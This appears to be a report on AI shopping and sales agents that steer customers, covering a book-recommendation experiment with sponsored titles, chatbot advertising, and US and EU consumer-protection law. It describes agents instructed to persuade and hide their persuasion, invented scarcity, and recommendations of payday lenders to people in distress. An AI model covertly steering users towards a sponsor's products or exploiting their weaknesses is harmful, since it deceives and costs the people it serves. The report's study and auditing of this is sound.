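Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran that experiment with 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between about $3 and $10. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

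One group used an ordinary search page. The other four talked to an agent built on one of five models, three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The last column of the table shows how well participants identified the promotion afterwards. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, and the column gives the group's average. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

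| Group | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Agent has instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
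| Chat, concealed persuasion | Agent has instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format alone made little difference, since the 4.4-point gap between the first two rows is not statistically significant. The instruction to persuade made a very large difference. Only 22.3 percent of people in the persuasion group reported noticing any bias, although those who did usually named the right books.

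When Salvi and colleagues examined the agents' methods, they found that outright false claims in favour of a book were rare, appearing only 3 points more often for sponsored books than for others. The agents linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often than they did other books. They were also more likely to attach caveats to the other books (by 55 points) or give them flat, minimal descriptions (by 42 points). These last two practices best predicted that a participant would choose a sponsored book, but the researchers did not vary them experimentally and can't be sure that they caused the choice. A detector would have to compare how the agent described every option, because it would miss both practices if it examined only the praise for the chosen book.

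Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had genuinely convinced people. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so many probably didn't care much which book they had chosen. Indifferent people are presumably easier to steer than people choosing a mortgage. Participants also didn't spend their own money. Because the sponsorship was random, the experiment doesn't show that steered participants ended up with worse books.

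The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, compared with an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. This supports the claim that customers assume an assistant's advice is meant to benefit them, since some valued the same book less once they knew why the agent had recommended it. However, most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

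### Paid content in consumer assistants

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States in February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promises that advertisements do not influence the answers, and that it labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate. When the test began, they appeared only to logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, and did not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics.

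Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not conversations. However, OpenAI uses the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to advertisements to decide which ones to show. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the auctions for advertising space. Therefore, although the promised separation keeps advertising out of the answer, what the user says still influences which advertisements appear.

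More advertising formats have appeared since then. In October, OpenAI introduced visual advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates a picture (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes a test of advertisements shown during the processing time between prompts. Both formats still keep the advertisement separate from the text of the answer.

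Other companies mostly extend their existing advertising systems, according to the survey in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Google places search and shopping advertisements above and below the AI-generated summaries on its results pages (AI Overviews), and in some markets inside them. Microsoft shows advertisements in its Copilot assistant. Meta AI has a shopping mode, and Perplexity lets users buy from product cards. A reader can more easily mistake an advertisement for advice when it appears inside a summary than when it appears underneath.

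### The dispute over labels

Defenders of labelled advertising have a good argument based on access. By August 2026 advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presents advertising as helping to keep a free version available to more than a billion people. People who would otherwise have no assistant may reasonably accept a marked advertisement under the answer. OpenAI also reported in March that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them.

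They can also argue that if the wrong lies in hiding the goal, a label removes it, even if just as many people go on to buy. Someone who sees that a book is sponsored, hears the agent's case for it and still wants it has made an informed choice. On this view, a label should be judged by whether customers understand the agent's goal, not by whether sales fall.

The book experiment gives some evidence on both questions. With the labels and the warning, 55.5 percent of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The labels may still have had an effect, since the reported standard errors give a rough range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, in separate studies, which makes the comparison less secure than one within a single study.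 But even a reduction of 12 points would leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book, far more than in the group where the agent only placed those books first.

The identification score rose to only 35.1 percent, although the agent's interface had marked the sponsored books throughout. Some participants may have read the labels but not thought of sponsorship as "bias", which is what the survey asked about. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but did not connect this with how the agent argued. The reaction to the full explanation fits their suggestion. The share of people who kept their book fell by as much among those who had seen the labels as among those who had not, so even people who had seen the labels seem to have learned something new from the explanation. The agents sometimes made matters worse by presenting sponsorship as a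 mark of quality.

A label also needs a specific item to mark. On a page of ten hotels, a customer can discount the ones marked as advertisements. Liu points out that an agent compresses the page into a sentence of advice, and a banner saying that a company may earn commission doesn't show which words the commission changed. Trust scores can't show whether an agent is steering its users either. Participants in the book experiment, including those the agent was steering, rated the chat more highly than the search page, so a company could steer its users heavily and see no drop in satisfaction.

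None of this is direct evidence against the arrangement OpenAI describes, in which the model that writes the answer has no commercial goal. The closest condition in the experiment used neutral descriptions, and 26.8 percent of participants in it chose a sponsored book. This suggests that keeping the sponsor out of the advice protects customers far better than labelling advice the sponsor has influenced.

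It is hard to know whether a company keeps advertising separate from the assistant's answers. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users can't check whether training has subtly tilted the answers towards an advertiser, and doubts that advertisers will stay content with a separate box. An individual user can't check this, but an auditor could put the same few thousand shopping questions to the assistant before and after a group of companies start advertising, and see whether it starts recommending them more often than similar companies that don't advertise. This test would miss a bias that was there from the start, and ordinary updates to the model would make the result less clear, but a large tilt would be hard to hide.

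Salvi and colleagues propose three remedies: a legal requirement to separate recommendations from commercial goals, independent audits of system prompts and behaviour, and limits on the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use. Jiang and colleagues recommend a register of operators' goals, which would help with the audits. Telling an agent to put customers first is not a reliable substitute. When Wu and colleagues did so, many models improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90 percent of cases, even when told to consider only the customer's interests.

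Customers can also protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. When Maier and colleagues added a short request for one, the share of replies recommending the sponsored flight fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent for the ten open models, and from 53.0 percent to zero for two from OpenAI. This defence is easy and very effective when the options differ mainly in price. It probably helps less with books or hotels, where the agent can bias the comparison by choosing what to compare, and it works only if the customer thinks to ask. It also does little when every option is bad. When Maier and colleagues had users in financial distress ask for help, the open models named a sponsoring payday lender or suggested that type of loan in 958 of 1,000 replies. A table comparing such lenders would still leave out the advice not to borrow.

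### The hotel conversation

The hotel's customer is chatting on the hotel's own website, knows that the agent is there to sell a room, and doesn't expect to hear that the place across the road is cheaper. Because the commercial goal is not hidden, the agent's attempt to make the sale is not manipulative under this view, even if the claim about the two rooms is false.

A defender could answer that the customer knows the general goal but not the particular one. The system prompt may tell the agent to close every sale the same evening, or to prefer a rate the customer can't cancel. An auditor with access to the prompt could delete that instruction and replay the message about payday many times. If the agent then usually said that waiting until Friday was sensible, the instruction had changed the advice in a way the customer couldn't see. But shop assistants also have targets that customers don't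 know about, and if this alone were manipulation, most ordinary selling would be manipulative. A hidden goal seems to matter when it contradicts what the customer reasonably believes about the adviser's role.

The verdict changes if the customer asks the same question of a general assistant or a travel site that claims to compare hotels. If that agent recommends this hotel to earn a commission, it has steered the customer, even if it says only "This one would suit you." The Federal Trade Commission similarly treats a seemingly objective ranking as deceptive when it conceals that companies paid for their positions.

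Some new products fall between these cases. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which users who click on an advertisement in ChatGPT start a conversation with a business's sponsored agent. The customer has chosen to talk to a seller, much as on the hotel's website. But they have just been talking to an assistant whose maker promises independent answers, and they may trust the sponsored agent in the same way. Whether its goal is hidden depends on whether customers notice and remember that the adviser has changed. A detector can't establish that by reading the sponsored agent's replies.

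## What United States law requires to be shown

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the FTC enforces, is the main federal law on how American businesses treat their customers. It bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, with a separate test for each. It does not mention manipulation, so a complaint that a sales agent manipulated someone has to claim that the agent misled customers or injured them in a way they could not avoid. Customers cannot sue under Section 5, but most states have similar laws that let them sue.

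### Deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company's representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, which means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to show that the claim fooled any particular customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. The company's motive is also irrelevant, which the former FTC official Sayyed (2026) calls well settled in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. Deception is thus easier to prove than manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, because their definition requires both an intention and an actual effect on the decision.

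The FTC presumes that express claims, such as "Only two rooms are left at this price," are material. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) explains that a business presumably believes customers care about a point it chooses to advertise. To prove this part of the case, the FTC would need little more than the transcript and the hotel's room count at the time.

A business must also have a reasonable basis for its factual claims, a duty called substantiation. This helps with cases that a simple fact-checker would miss. If a hotel's agent has no availability data and writes "only two left" on a night when two rooms happen to be free, the claim is true, but the hotel had no basis for making it. A hotel that kept no records would probably be in a weak position for the same reason.

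A literally true statement can still deceive. If the hotel has two rooms at $140 and 38 more at $141, the agent's message falsely implies that the hotel is nearly full. The FTC judges what a message implies by looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so it would read the whole conversation. If the words don't make the implied meaning clear, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as expert opinion, customers' testimony or a copy test, in which researchers show people a message and ask what they took it to mean. An auditor could show the hotel conversation to a few hundred people and ask how many rooms they think are free.

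Vague praise is harder to challenge because the FTC generally does not pursue puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take literally. "You'd love the suite" is therefore safe, even if the flattery is calculated. The FTC also looks closely before acting against sellers of cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a shop that deceives its regulars soon loses them. A hotel is less likely to lose business this way if most of its guests visit the city only once.

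### Unfairness

The agent's last sentence, "that's one worry you can put behind you", contains no claim that a record could disprove, so the FTC would probably have to challenge it as unfair. Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

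Substantial injury usually means lost money. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small loss to many people can be enough, but distress alone ordinarily is not. If an agent's tactic led 5,000 customers to pay $25 more than they otherwise would have, the injury would total $125,000. Chat logs show how often an agent used the tactic, but not how many customers paid because of it. The FTC would need payment and cancellation records to establish that, and preferably a comparison with similar customers on whom the agent did not use the tactic. An operator that tests which messages sell more will already have such a comparison.

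The second condition is the main obstacle. In its 1980 statement, the FTC said it normally relies on consumers to survey the alternatives and avoid the bad ones. The hotel's customer could have closed the chat window and waited until Friday. If the claims about rooms and price were false, the customer could not have known, but the FTC could then bring a deception case instead. If they were true, the customer had useful information and a free choice, and the remark about worry would be very hard to condemn under federal law. Unfairness better fits an agent that charges people without their consent or keeps changing the subject when they try to cancel.

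The table sets out what the FTC would need for four examples.

| What the agent writes | Test | Evidence in the chat log | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only two rooms are left", with forty free | Deception by express claim | The exact words and the time | The room count at that time |
| "Only two rooms are left at this price", with 38 more at $141 | Deception by implied claim | The whole conversation | A survey of how customers read it |
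| "That's one worry you can put behind you" | Unfairness | How often the agent wrote such lines, and to whom | Payments, cancellations and a comparison group |
| "This one would suit you", from a comparison site that earns a commission | Deception by omission | Whether the agent disclosed the commission | The commission contract, and what customers expect of the site |

### Customers who are easier to exploit

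The law takes account of vulnerability. Under the 1983 statement, when a company targets a particular group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. The 1980 statement includes undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients, among the practices that can stop people from protecting themselves.

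Both statements date from a time when sellers chose their audience in advance. A hotel that deploys one agent for everybody, and lets it adapt its messages to each customer, can say that it targeted no one. A regulator could respond with a measurement like that of Jiang and colleagues, comparing how an agent treats customers who say money is tight with how it treats those who say it is no problem. It is unclear whether a court would accept such a difference as targeting.

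The group standard also helps customers who lack knowledge more than customers who lack money. People who know little about insurance are easier to mislead about a policy, so judging a claim from their position can change whether it counts as misleading. Being short of money does not change how a customer understands "two rooms are left." Poverty matters more in showing injury, and a case based on injury is the harder of the two to bring.

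### Staff guidance on scarcity and chatbots

The FTC's fullest treatment of dark patterns is its 2022 staff report, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*. The report lists false scarcity and false urgency among the designs that create false beliefs. Its examples are countdown timers on offers with no real deadline and claims that an item is almost sold out when it is well stocked. These examples all involve untrue claims, so they don't cover an honest low-stock message.

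Michael Atleson, then an FTC attorney, dealt more directly with sales agents in *The Luring Test*, a May 2023 post on the FTC's business blog. Atleson warned that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it leads people to act against their intended goals, and wrote that people should know when an AI product steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the FTC had removed more than 300 business guidance posts from its website, including this one. Section 5 has not changed and the posts were never binding, but businesses can no longer treat them as the FTC's current advice.

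### Dark-pattern cases

These five companies settled with the FTC in 2025. The middle column gives the FTC's allegations.

| Company | Alleged conduct | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel | $2.5 billion |
| Instacart | Advertised "free delivery" but charged a service fee, and enrolled people in a paid membership without proper consent | $60 million |
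| Cognosphere, publisher of the game *Genshin Impact* | Misled children and other players about the cost and odds of winning prizes | $20 million |
| Match Group | Misrepresented the terms of a subscription guarantee and made cancelling difficult | $14 million |
| Chegg | Made it hard to cancel and kept charging some people who had asked to | $7.5 million |

These cases mostly concern screens, prices and subscriptions, and none centered on a shortage invented in a conversation. But they show that a company's internal documents can be good evidence. In the Amazon case, the FTC obtained documents in which employees discussed unwanted subscriptions, and one called them "an unspoken cancer". For a sales agent, the equivalent evidence would be the system prompt and the sales figures that the operator used to choose that prompt.

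Part of the Amazon case rested on a narrower statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. It requires a business that sells a renewing subscription online to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel. An agent that signs customers up in a chat must meet the same requirements, and the transcript is good evidence of whether it did.

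### Cases about AI

Nearly all of the FTC's AI cases concern what a company said about its AI product. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a review of recent cases for the law firm Holland & Knight, DiResta (2026) describes several:

- Air AI, which sold conversational AI, allegedly misled small businesses about likely earnings and refunds. The proposed order carries an $18 million judgment.
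- FBA Machine allegedly promised income from online shops run with AI software. Its $15.7 million judgment is partly suspended because the defendants cannot pay it all.
- A media company and two partners sold "Active Listening", which they said could target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the FTC, they were reselling email lists. The media company is to pay $880,000 and the partners $25,000 each.
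- Workado allegedly overstated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text.

Air AI's case comes closest to the subject because businesses were meant to use its product to talk to their customers, but the FTC's complaint was about what Air AI told the businesses. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, list five AI cases in their joint filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), and point out that each concerned a claim about what a product could do. Neither list contains a case about what a language model told a shopper.

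Regulators have already brought cases over fake messages sent by older software. In 2014 the dating company JDI Dating agreed to pay $616,165 after the FTC alleged that it had sent users messages from computer-generated profiles to get them to upgrade to a paid membership. In 2024 the messaging app NGL agreed to pay $5 million. According to the complaint, it sent users fake messages that seemed to come from people they knew, and then sold them a subscription that would supposedly reveal the senders. A language model can write more convincing messages than either company used, but the legal claim would be the same.

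In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the chatbot on its website wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision applied the law of negligent misrepresentation and is not binding in the United States.

The FTC could order companies to hand over evidence for a case it brings. In September 2025 it required seven companies with consumer chatbots to report on their safety practices, data handling and ways of making money, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). That inquiry was about children's safety, but the FTC could use the same power to demand system prompts and chat logs.

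The FTC would more likely pursue the operator than the company that supplied the model. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. DiResta explains that the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that users would break the law with it. A supplier that advertised fake urgency as a feature could not argue that it had no reason to know. Two of the suppliers that Mathur and colleagues found advertised deceptive messages in this way.

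### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026, the FTC published a draft policy that comes closer to addressing hidden steering than any of these cases. President Trump had asked for it in a December 2025 executive order, and both sitting commissioners voted to publish it. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their AI systems' outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives".

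The argument is that AI companies advertise their systems as designed to give the best answer they can, so consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers. A company that secretly designs its system for another purpose breaks that expectation and so deceives them. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology are not deception on their own, but a company may still deceive people if it misrepresents how likely those mistakes are.

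The FTC's main example is a model trained to correct what its developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. In the draft, the FTC also criticises a Colorado law that makes companies liable for certain discriminatory outcomes of AI systems. It argues that such a law could push developers to distort accurate outputs, and that federal law overrides state laws that require deception.

A company can avoid liability by disclosing its other objectives, but the disclosure must be clear and conspicuous enough to change what consumers expect. According to PPC Land, the more a system departs from those expectations, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

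The comment period closed on 31 July, and on 19 August 2026 DiResta still described the statement as proposed. A final version would tell companies how the FTC reads Section 5, but it would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove each case.

### Whether it would cover commercial steering

The draft's examples are mostly political, but its central sentence is much broader. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the FTC believes that companies are likely to deceive people if they direct an AI system, without adequate disclosure, "toward unexpected objectives" that differ from what its users asked for or could reasonably expect. Earning a commission is an unexpected objective if the user thinks the advice is independent. The FTC also lists profit among the motives that do not affect liability.

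Suppose a travel site promises to find the best hotel for each customer, but its agent recommends a hotel more often when it pays a higher commission. On the draft's reasoning, the site has promised one objective and secretly pursued another. The FTC would still have to show that the commission was material. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues offers some evidence that it is, because a few participants gave up their book after learning which books were sponsored.

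A "Sponsored" label might not be a sufficient defence. Participants in that experiment often failed to identify the promoted books even when labels marked them, so a company would have trouble arguing that the label had changed what its customers expected.

The hotel's own agent is different because nobody expects it to be neutral. If it invents a shortage, the ordinary test for deception already covers the claim. It is also unclear whether the draft applies to businesses like hotels. The Federal Register describes the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as applying to companies that "market" AI systems, whereas a hotel markets rooms. The law firm BCLP, in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), thinks the statement's implications extend to virtually any company whose AI tool produces output for users.

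### The objections

Most of the critics argue that the government should not judge whether an AI system's answers are politically neutral. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF regard the draft as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. They argue that developers have to make value choices to produce a useful model, so there is no unaltered version to compare it with. They also fear that the FTC will use a vague standard to pressure companies the administration dislikes.

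Szóka and colleagues, writing for the think tank TechFreedom, reach a similar conclusion from the FTC's precedents. They note that the FTC has never policed encyclopedias or news organisations for bias, and they consider slogans such as "truth-seeking" to be puffery. They add that dissatisfied users can compare answers from several AI services and switch.

These objections are much weaker against commercial steering. Szóka and colleagues accept that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive, as the FTC has long held about search engines that do not mark paid results. Speech that proposes a sale has weaker constitutional protection than political speech. A regulator could also get a usable baseline by requiring the operator to run the same agent with and without the commission. Customers can only switch to a more honest adviser if they notice the steering, and most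 participants in the book experiment did not.

Sayyed's criticism matters more for sales agents because it concerns proof. The FTC bases its inference about consumer expectations on advertising slogans and a figure suggesting that more than 90 percent of users do not check AI answers. Sayyed replies that failing to check an answer shows that people rely on it, not what they believe about how a company designed its system. The FTC would need surveys or testimony about that company's customers. Sayyed also objects that the draft singles out left-wing objectives while exempting safety refusals. Sayyed proposes a neutral rule under which an undisclosed objective would be deceptive only if it defeated a specific expectation, supported by evidence, on a material point. A secret commission could meet that test, which a regulator could apply without judging anyone's politics.

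The dispute over state law has little to do with selling. EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state's AI law, and that only Congress can override such laws. Sayyed notes that a company could usually comply with both state and federal law by following the state's rules and telling users it does so.

As an alternative, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also suggest requiring companies to disclose the system prompts of commercial AI models, which would help auditors of sales agents. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. They argue that because the prompts already exist, a company would not have to describe its motives in words the government chose. If the rule extended to operators, an auditor could read the hotel's instructions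 and see whether it had asked for a sale that night. The prompt would not reveal a preference the agent learned in training, so the auditor would still have to test how the agent behaves.

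## What European Union law prohibits

The European Union's main law on selling to consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Like Section 5 in the United States, it bans misleading claims. It also bans aggressive selling, even when every claim is true. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act add narrower bans on manipulation. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a Digital Fairness Act, but the proposal is not law.

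### False claims under the Directive

A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so this one exists in 27 national versions. It applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. An American hotel whose AI agent sells a room to someone in Dublin therefore has to comply. National authorities enforce these laws, and harmed consumers can also claim remedies such as compensation, which they cannot do under Section 5.

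Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though the facts are correct. The false impression must concern a listed subject, such as availability or price, and must be likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. An authority does not need to find a customer whose decision changed.

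If the hotel has forty rooms available at $140, "Only two rooms are left at this price" is false information about availability. If only two cost $140 and the rest cost $141, the statement is true but probably still misleading, as it would be in the United States.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice make it hard for an operator to avoid liability by blaming its model. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels were available only through it on particular dates. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but broke the agreement. The Court held that a misleading claim is unfair even if the trader took proper care. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave one subscriber the wrong end date for a period he had paid for. The Court held that one mistake to one customer can be a misleading practice, whether or not the company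 intended it. A hotel could therefore be liable if its AI agent mistakenly told a single customer that rooms were running out.

Under Article 12 of the Directive, courts and authorities can require a trader to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader does not. If the hotel has no records, it could therefore lose the case even though a fact-checker would have to mark its claim as uncheckable.

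#### The blacklist entry on limited time

An annex to the Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show any likely effect on the average consumer. Entry 7 bans falsely stating that a product, or particular terms for it, will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed one. "The price ends tonight" fits this entry closely if the price will be the same tomorrow. Since the entry refers to the trader's purpose, a hotel could argue that a faulty price feed caused the false statement, but Article 6 would still apply.

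In its 2021 guidance on the Directive, the Commission treats false claims about limited stock, such as "only two rooms are left", as a form of false claim about limited time. The guidance doesn't bind courts, so Article 6 is the safer basis for a case against a false stock claim.

European authorities have dealt with such messages on hotel websites. In 2019 Booking.com promised the Commission and national authorities that it would make clear that "last room available" referred only to rooms on its own site. It also promised not to present an offer as limited in time if the same price would still be available afterwards.

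### Pressure and undue influence

Articles 8 and 9 of the Directive deal with aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if, through harassment, coercion or undue influence, it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and so is likely to change their decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

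The Court of Justice applied this test in *Orange Polska* (2019). A telephone company had sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts to sign on the spot. The Court held that the courier's presence alone did not make the practice aggressive, but that the practice could become aggressive if the courier made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking, for example by announcing that any delay would mean worse terms. The hotel's agent made a similar announcement to a customer who wanted to wait until Friday.

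The comparison has limits, because a customer can close a chat window more easily than they can send away someone at the door, and a true warning about tomorrow's price is useful. But authorities have found undue pressure on websites too. In 2020 Hungary's competition authority fined Booking.com 2.5 billion forints, about €7 million, partly for messages about how many other people were looking at a hotel. It considered that these messages put psychological pressure on customers to book early.

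Article 9 lists factors for deciding whether a practice is aggressive. They include timing, persistence, and knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. This third factor is the closest EU law comes to the view that manipulation is the use of a customer's weakness. It could apply to the agent's last sentence, "If you pay now, that's one worry you can put behind you", even though that sentence makes no false claim.

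An authority would still have a difficult case. Being short of money until payday may not be grave enough to impair someone's judgment. The hotel could also argue that it did not know about the problem because only its software had read the message. A court would probably reject that argument, because otherwise businesses could avoid the rule by replacing sales staff with software. The authority would also have to show that the hotel had a position of power over a customer who was free to book elsewhere.

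### The average and the vulnerable consumer

Most of these tests refer to the average consumer, whom EU law describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can still impair this consumer's decisions. An authority can therefore argue that a scarcity message works on ordinary people, without showing that the people targeted were unusually vulnerable.

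Under Article 5(3), authorities judge a practice from the position of the average member of a vulnerable group if the trader could reasonably foresee that it would distort only that group's decisions. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The list does not include poverty, debt or distress.

In its 2021 guidance, the Commission treats the list as a set of examples and says that a person can be vulnerable in one situation and not in another. The guidance also covers data-driven persuasion by online traders, who know more about each consumer than earlier sellers did and can keep adjusting their methods as they learn what works. The Commission considers that using information about a consumer's vulnerabilities to sell to them can amount to undue influence. One of its examples is a trader that detects a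 teenager's vulnerable mood and shows them emotional advertisements. Another is a consumer whom a bank has turned away for being unable to pay, and who then receives credit offers designed to exploit this.

The second example resembles a sales agent that can see a customer's missed payments. In such a case, an authority would need the operator's data as well as the transcript. The guidance also suggests an answer to the hotel's point about power, because detailed knowledge of a consumer can itself give a trader an advantage.

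### Article 5 of the AI Act

The AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

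Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans cover selling an AI system as well as using it, so they can apply to a developer that falls outside the Directive because it sold nothing to the consumer.

The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They cover physical, psychological and financial harm. To judge whether harm is significant, authorities should consider its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. According to the guidelines, a system can fall under the first ban if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. An auditor therefore doesn't need to find an instruction to manipulate in the system prompt.

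The guidelines cover financial hardship more broadly than Article 5(3) of the Directive. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation. One example in the guidelines is an AI system that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor districts who are in dire financial difficulty. Loneliness does not count as such a situation, because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may fall under the first ban.

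Most ordinary sales fall below the bans' harm threshold. Paying $140 for one hotel night is unlikely to count as significant harm, even for someone who is short of money. If a hotel chain's agent used invented deadlines to make 100,000 guests each pay $25 too much, they would lose $2.5 million in total. An authority could try to add up these losses under Article 5(1)(a), which mentions significant harm to a "group of persons". That would be harder under Article 5(1)(b), which refers only to harm to the exploited person or another person. A sales agent that persuades an indebted customer to take a ruinous loan would be a much stronger case under either ban.

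The AI Act also requires people to be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The hotel's customer would learn from this that a machine is writing, but not what the hotel has instructed it to achieve.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't mention significant harm or a position of power, so it looks better suited to regulating sales agents than the AI Act does.

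Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which are services such as marketplaces and social networks that publish information supplied by their users. A hotel selling its own rooms on its own website is not an online platform. Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers, which include most of what a sales agent might do. For example, if a marketplace's agent invents a shortage to make a sale, the Directive covers it, so Article 25 does not.

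It is also unsettled whether the Digital Services Act applies to AI agents. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this depends on whether agents count as "intermediary services". The Commission is assessing that question, and Italy's communications and competition authorities disagree about it.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would repeal the Directive and carry over its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, including the blacklist. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state. The Commission says it chose a regulation mainly because national versions of the Directive have led to different interpretations, and because it can take over enforcement in certain cases only if the rules apply directly. The proposal follows a 2024 review which found, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, that the core consumer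 laws were still relevant but had only partly achieved their aims.

#### The ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. Article 10 would apply to every trader's online interface, including the hotel's own website, which Article 25 does not cover.

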